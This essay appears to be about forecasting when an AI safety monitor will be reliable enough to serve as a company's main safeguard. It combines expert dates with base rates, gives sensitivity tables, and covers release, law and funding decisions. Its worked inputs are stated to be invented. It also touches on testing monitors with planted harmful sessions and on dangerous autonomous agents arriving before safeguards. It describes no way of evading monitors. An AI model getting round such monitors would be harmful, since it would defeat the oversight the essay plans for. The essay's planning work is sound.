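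Release audits look more like medical screening, because the auditor is searching for a rare condition in a subject that seems healthy. Doctors can measure how often a screening test is wrong by following patients for years to see who develops cancer, whereas AI companies mostly have to test their audits on flaws they planted themselves.

Software verification is the best comparison for assurance that a model has no dangerous aims. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, a way of reasoning about every possible run of a programme at once. In 2003 a tool based on it, Astrée, proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of a class of errors that includes division by zero. This was a much narrower achievement than the error-free software that the Japanese panel had forecast for 2009. Interpretability researchers may also be able to rule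 out well-defined faults long before they can rule out dangerous aims in general. However, nobody has yet defined a dangerous aim as exactly as division by zero is defined.

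## How much weight should a placement get in a forecast?

An expert's date and a base rate usually disagree. Suppose an interpretability researcher expects a monitor to be good enough to serve as a company's main safeguard in two years, while comparable techniques took about six. (These and the other inputs to the example are invented.) A planner could believe either number, but a date between them is usually a safer bet, and it should lie nearer to whichever source tends to be less wrong. A forecaster can find such a date in six steps:

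1. Rewrite the placement as a statement that someone could check.
2. Choose a base rate.
3. Correct the expert's date for known bias.
4. Combine the two, giving more weight to the more precise.
5. Allow for the chance that the technique is never ready.
6. Update on named signs of progress.

The middle steps follow a procedure for correcting expert guesses that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky proposed in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. If the publisher's guesses correlate at 0.6 with actual sales, the corrected estimate keeps 60% of the difference: $4{,}000 + 0.6 \times 8{,}000 = 8{,}800$. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had tested the procedure systematically. Their version has no counterpart to the fifth step, because every published book has a sales figure, whereas a safety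 technique may never be ready.

### Making the placement checkable

"Good enough in two years" is too vague to check. A checkable version might be that by December 2028, a monitor running on a newly released model will catch at least 90% of the harmful sessions an outside team plants and flag no more than one harmless session in 10,000.

The forecaster should then ask the expert again. The expert may have meant a convincing demonstration, for which two years is reasonable, and may say five years for the stricter statement. The forecaster has to ask before correcting for bias, or they could mistake a difference in definition for optimism and adjust a date the expert gave for a different question.

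### Choosing a base rate

Kahneman and Tversky called the set of comparable cases a reference class. They gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a problem with hardly any comparable cases. To get round this, they suggested asking how far projects overran instead of how long they took. Planners can be too optimistic in the same way about projects as different as a helicopter and a software tool.

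*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers on correcting plans with past results, lists the choice of reference class as one of the main difficulties. A broad class mixes unlike projects, and a narrow one contains too few. Some classes are empty. For example, nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so one team cited in the review argued for comparing fusion with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Forecasters of interpretability face much the same problem.

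A character in the online dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* objects to this way of reasoning. The character argues that flips of one coin are alike but processes with different internal mechanisms are not, so we can learn little about one from the record of another. The objection has some merit here. The five older detection techniques in the previous section had a median wait of 16 years, while NASA's aircraft technologies took a median of 7.8 years to go from readiness level 4 to level 8. The two periods also start at different points. The 16 years run from a first result to routine use, and the monitor is already partway there because Anthropic runs one as a backup.

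Six years is therefore a judgement, but the forecaster can repeat the calculation with another reference class and see whether the decision changes. Using a whole class also seems better than picking one vivid comparison. *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, a study of private-equity investments by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, found that a reference class did better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew.

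The forecaster also needs the spread of the class, $s_b$, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the waits. On a logarithmic scale, going from two years to four is as far as going from four to eight. This suits waiting times, which can be five times longer than expected but can't be shorter than zero. In research that El-Khoury and Kenley review, the times between readiness levels fitted a bell curve on this scale. The example uses $s_b = 0.8$, which means that about two-thirds of comparable techniques have waits between 2.7 and 13 years. The 12 NASA totals have a similar spread, 0.81.

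### Correcting the expert

In the example, milestones take 1.5 times as long as this kind of expert predicts, so two years becomes three. Real evidence for such a factor is mixed. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 106 software projects at one company, which on average took twice as long as estimated. Todd's estimate for the leaders of AI companies implies a factor between one and three. But Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts were too early about as often as too late. AI researchers' dates for mathematics, for example, were far too late. The factor should come from the record of similar people forecasting similar milestones, because without one a large correction is another guess.

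The spread of expert error, $s_e$, should also come from a record of past errors, because experts' own ranges are much too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value, it typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters were an exception because they forecast the same thing every day and soon learn the result, but nobody forecasting a safety technique has had that practice.

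The example uses $s_e = 0.7$, so about two-thirds of true waits fall between half and twice the wait implied by the corrected date. Unbiased forecasts with that spread would miss by no more than 30% of the horizon about 34% of the time. In Fye and colleagues' data, 38–39% of forecasts for the next ten years were that accurate. For longer horizons the figure was 14%, which corresponds to a spread of nearly 1.8. Both spreads are somewhat too large, because the rates count events that never happened as misses.

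### The formula

The expert's weight is

$$w = \frac{1/s_e^2}{1/s_e^2 + 1/s_b^2}$$

The quantity $1/s^2$ is called precision, so the expert's weight is the expert's share of the total precision. Halving a source's spread quadruples its precision. With spreads of 0.7 and 0.8, the precisions are 2.04 and 1.56, and the expert's weight is $2.04/3.60$, or about 0.57. The combined median $m$ is a weighted average on the logarithmic scale:

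$$\ln m = w \ln t_e + (1-w)\ln t_b = 0.57 \ln 3 + 0.43 \ln 6 \approx 1.40$$

Here $t_e$ is the corrected expert date and $t_b$ is the base-rate median. Undoing the logarithm gives $m \approx 4$ years. The combined spread is $s = 1/\sqrt{3.60} \approx 0.53$, which is narrower than either source's spread because the formula treats the two as independent evidence.

So far the forecast assumes that the monitor will be ready eventually. If $q$ is the chance that it never is, then

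$$P(\text{ready within } t) = (1-q)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln t - \ln m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a point. The example sets $q$ at 30%, the share of Japanese Delphi topics that stayed unrealised after decades. The base rate can't supply this number, because it leaves out the failures. The chance that the monitor is ready within two years is then 0.7 × 0.09, or about 6%. Within five years it is 0.7 × 0.66, or about 46%, and within ten years 67%. It passes 50% after about five and a half years, noticeably later than the four-year median, which leaves out the chance of never.

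We can check whether $s_e$ is reasonable by calculating how often the expert would put two randomly chosen techniques in the right order. With these two spreads, the rate is about 77%. That may be too high, since the Japanese panel of 2019 expected unmanned farms before natural-sounding text. If the rate is only 65%, the weight should be about 0.21, which makes the combined median 5.2 years.

### Which inputs matter most

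The table changes one input at a time. The median covers only cases where the monitor eventually becomes ready, while the probabilities include the chance that it never does.

| Input changed | Median, years | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 6% | 46% |
| No correction for bias | 3.2 | 13% | 56% |
| Expert dates run 2 times too short | 4.8 | 3% | 38% |
| Base-rate median of 3 years | 3.0 | 15% | 58% |
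| Base-rate median of 16 years | 6.2 | 1% | 24% |
| Expert spread of 0.35 | 3.4 | 4% | 63% |
| Expert spread of 1.4 | 5.1 | 6% | 35% |
| 10% chance of never | 4.1 | 8% | 59% |
| 50% chance of never | 4.1 | 5% | 33% |

The choice of base rate changes the five-year probability most, by 34 percentage points between the two reference classes tried. The expert's spread changes it by 28 points, the chance that the technique never matures by 26, and the bias factor by 18. This ranking depends on the range tried for each input, but all the ranges are plausible for a technique this new. Agreeing on which reference class fits the monitor therefore matters more than settling whether the expert means two years or two and a half.

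The two-year probability never rises above 15% in the table. A company can use that result without settling the other disagreements.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the expert's error and the base rate's error are independent, but they are probably related. The researcher may already have considered how long earlier tools took, in which case the forecaster counts the same history twice. And if AI greatly speeds up safety research, both dates will be too late. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a method that allows for dependence and found the combined forecast quite sensitive to it. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the monitor's five-year probability stays at 46%, but its two-year probability rises from 6% to 11% because the combined spread is wider.

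Correlation between experts limits how much a larger panel can add. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) shows that if every pair of equally good experts has a correlation of $\rho$, even a very large group is worth at most $1/\rho$ independent experts. If the correlation is 0.5, the limit is two. Interpretability researchers read the same papers and often work for the same few companies, so ten who agree on a date may be worth little more than one.

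The other main assumption is that errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) tested forecasts of technology costs and found that the errors were well described by a Student distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has fatter tails, meaning that extreme results are more likely. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found still fatter tails in the cost overruns of 5,392 IT projects, and similar ones in the schedules of a subset. They think the cause may be that components depend on each other, so a fault in one sets off faults in others. A monitor that depends on the model, the software running it and the people reading its alarms could fail in the same way.

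Replacing the combined bell curve with a heavy-tailed Student t distribution (three degrees of freedom, an arbitrary choice) gives the monitor a 10% chance of working within two years and a 45% chance within five. The change affects very late dates more. If the monitor eventually works, the chance that it takes more than 20 years rises from about 0.1% to 3%.

The formula also gives poor results when the sources disagree strongly. If the base rate were 26 years instead of six, the combined median would be about 7.7 years and the middle 80% of the forecast would run from 3.9 to 15 years. That range excludes both the expert's corrected three years and the base rate's 26. A disagreement that large usually means one source is wrong about what kind of technique this is, so the forecaster should keep two separate forecasts and average their probabilities. With the original inputs, averaging gives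 a 14% chance within two years and 43% within five. The five-year figure is nearly the same under both methods, but the two-year figure is more than double what the formula gives, so forecasters shouldn't quote it to the nearest percentage point.

### Would simpler weights do as well?

The economists John Bates and Clive Granger proposed weights of this kind in 1969, and *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research that followed. Combining forecasts usually improves accuracy, but a plain average, which ignores each forecaster's record, often beats theoretically better weights. The usual explanation is that analysts have to estimate the weights from limited data, and the estimation errors outweigh the gain from better weights. Early studies also found that weights did better when they ignored the correlations between forecasters, because those correlations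 were so hard to estimate. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), a study of inflation surveys, still uses a plain average as its main benchmark because it is hard to beat in practice.

The strongest evidence for unequal weights comes from the risk analyst Roger Cooke's method. An analyst asks each expert test questions with known answers, then gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and still contain the truth as often as they should. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used data from 530 experts on 580 quantities. Weighting by test performance gave a 65% improvement over averaging the experts' best guesses. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights gave a 46% improvement, so most of the gain came from asking experts how unsure they were.

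Other tests of the method gave similar results. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes 45 experiments, and the method beat equal weights in 44 of them. However, those comparisons were scored with the same formula that sets the weights, which may have favoured the method. In a simulation with eight experts and 20 test questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that performance weights reduced error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Optimising the weights further put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and gave little or no additional improvement.

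It also takes a lot of data to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration (how well stated confidence matches results) would take 1,546 judgements. No AI safety researcher has a record close to that long, so $s_e$ can describe a group of forecasters but can't rank the individuals in it. In the monitor example, equal weights would give a median of 4.2 years instead of 4.1. A forecaster may as well use equal weights if the spreads are uncertain and similar.

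When a panel of experts estimates a date, the median is safer than the mean. Cooke (2026) found in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that errors in experts' single best guesses appear to have very fat tails, and simulations showed that averages of such numbers may not stabilize as the group grows.

In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) more directly tested combining human judgement with another kind of forecast, by adding the predictions of two online crowds to computer models of COVID-19 in the United States. The combination predicted cases better than the models alone, and deaths about as well. There were only six forecasts of each, looking two or three weeks ahead, so this is weak support for mixing sources over several years.

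### Do base rates improve plans?

Economists can measure their past errors because they forecast inflation every quarter, but a city plans and builds a particular railway only once. Cantarelli and colleagues found that base rates from past projects usually improved estimates, with several exceptions. In one study of a building project, base rates beat other methods only when the past projects were similar enough. For roads in Iceland, existing estimates were already good, so there was little to correct. A long case study of a large Danish public project found no improvement, and its author blamed the politics of producing estimates.

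The review also includes combinations like the one used here. In a simulation, combining a base rate with a model of the specific project gave a smaller error than using either alone. This result is expected mathematically when certain assumptions hold, but the simulation could not test whether they hold for real projects.

In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, adjusting the estimates with base rates would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that paid off. Likewise, a forecaster who moves the forecast for every safety technique towards the usual wait will be wrong about the rare one that arrives quickly. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association's advice to use base rates in addition to ordinary methods, which seems right for safety techniques too.

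Forecasters can also adjust their estimates to offset a known correction. Cantarelli and colleagues report that project sponsors may submit a lower estimate because they expect officials to raise it. If AI companies knew that regulators multiplied every timeline by 1.5, some would shorten theirs, and the factor would stop working.

### Updating the forecast

A forecaster should write down in advance which events would change the forecast. Suppose an outside team will run the test of planted sessions within a year. The forecaster thinks the monitor has a 50% chance of passing if it is on course to be ready within five years, and a 15% chance if it isn't. A pass raises the five-year probability from 46% to 74%, and a failure lowers it to 33%. These inputs are also invented, but writing them down in advance stops people from treating every result as encouraging.

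Promising laboratory results should get less weight than this. El-Khoury and Kenley found that early speed predicted later speed only at the lower readiness levels, and a monitor intended as the main safeguard is already at about level 5.

Delay is also evidence that a technology may never arrive. If the monitor isn't ready after three years, the chance that it never will be rises from 30% to 37%, and after five years it is 55%. An expert who after five years still says "two more years" is repeating the pattern of the Japanese cancer forecasts.

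### Planning a release, writing a law, funding research

The probability should be the same for every user, but the action it justifies depends on the consequences of a mistake. According to figures that Cantarelli and colleagues cite for rail projects, a sponsor who accepts a 50% risk of going over budget should raise the initial estimate by 40%, while one who accepts only a 10% risk should raise it by 68%. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* extended such uplifts from costs to schedules and benefits.

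A company planning to release a model can compare two possible regrets. Let $L$ be the loss if it counts on the monitor and the monitor isn't ready, and $D$ the cost of preparing another safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary. Counting on the monitor makes sense only if

$$p > \frac{L}{L+D}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the monitor is ready by the release date. If $L$ is nine times $D$, the company needs $p$ above 90%. In the example no date is late enough, because the 30% chance of never caps the probability at 70%. Adding a few years to the schedule can't fix that. The company has to prepare the other safeguard or make the release depend on the monitor passing its test.

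A legislator has less freedom to change course. If a law required every developer to use such a monitor in five years, there would be a 54% chance that none existed by then. The law could instead take effect a fixed time after an independent body confirms that a monitor meets a stated standard. A fixed deadline is easier to defend for attestation, as it was for signed telephone calls. In that case the law itself changes when the technology will be ready, so the forecaster should give one probability with the law and another without it.

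A funder can accept much longer odds than someone who needs the technique to be ready. A technique with a 6% chance of being ready in two years is a bad one to depend on, but it may be an excellent one to fund. Funders should consider how much their money changes that probability, and the chance that the technique never works. If two approaches each have an independent 30% chance of never working, the chance that both fail is 9%. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues argue in *Differential technology development* (2022) that the order in which technologies arrive can reduce harm, for example when low-emission energy arrives early enough to limit climate damage. Funding that brings a safety technique forward by a year can therefore be valuable even if the technique would have arrived anyway.

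It is better to keep the consequences of error out of the forecast itself. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that the best weights change when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other, so a planner could build caution into the date. But a reader who doesn't know this may add another margin, or may take the date for an unadjusted estimate and relax.

### Late safety, early capability

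Release plans often depend on two forecasts, one for a dangerous capability and one for the technique that would make it safe to use. Suppose AI agents able to do serious damage unsupervised have a median date five years away, with a spread of 0.7, and the monitor has the forecast above. The capability then has a 58% chance of coming first, even though the monitor's median date is about a year earlier. Thirty percentage points of that come from the chance that the monitor is never ready, and the rest comes from the overlap between the two forecasts.

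If the capability forecast is twice as long as it should be, so that the true median is 2.5 years, the chance that the capability comes first rises to 80%. This combination of errors is plausible, because forecasters have predicted that several AI capabilities would arrive later than they did, and have expected error-free software far too early. Each error shortens the time available for the safeguard, and a planner who checks the two forecasts separately may think that each is only slightly off.

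Faster AI research could bring both dates forward, but this would help only slightly. If the two waits had a correlation of 0.5, the chance in the original case would fall from 58% to 56%, because a shared speed-up makes no difference if the monitor never works.

With the opposite pair of errors, an early monitor and a late capability, a company pays for a safeguard before it needs one. If it also delays a release, patients or scientists may wait longer for something useful. These problems mostly end when the company notices the mistake. When the capability comes first, people can be harmed before anyone notices, and the company has to choose between holding back a finished product and releasing it without the planned safeguard. It can make that choice easier by deciding, before the capability arrives, what it will do if the monitor is late.
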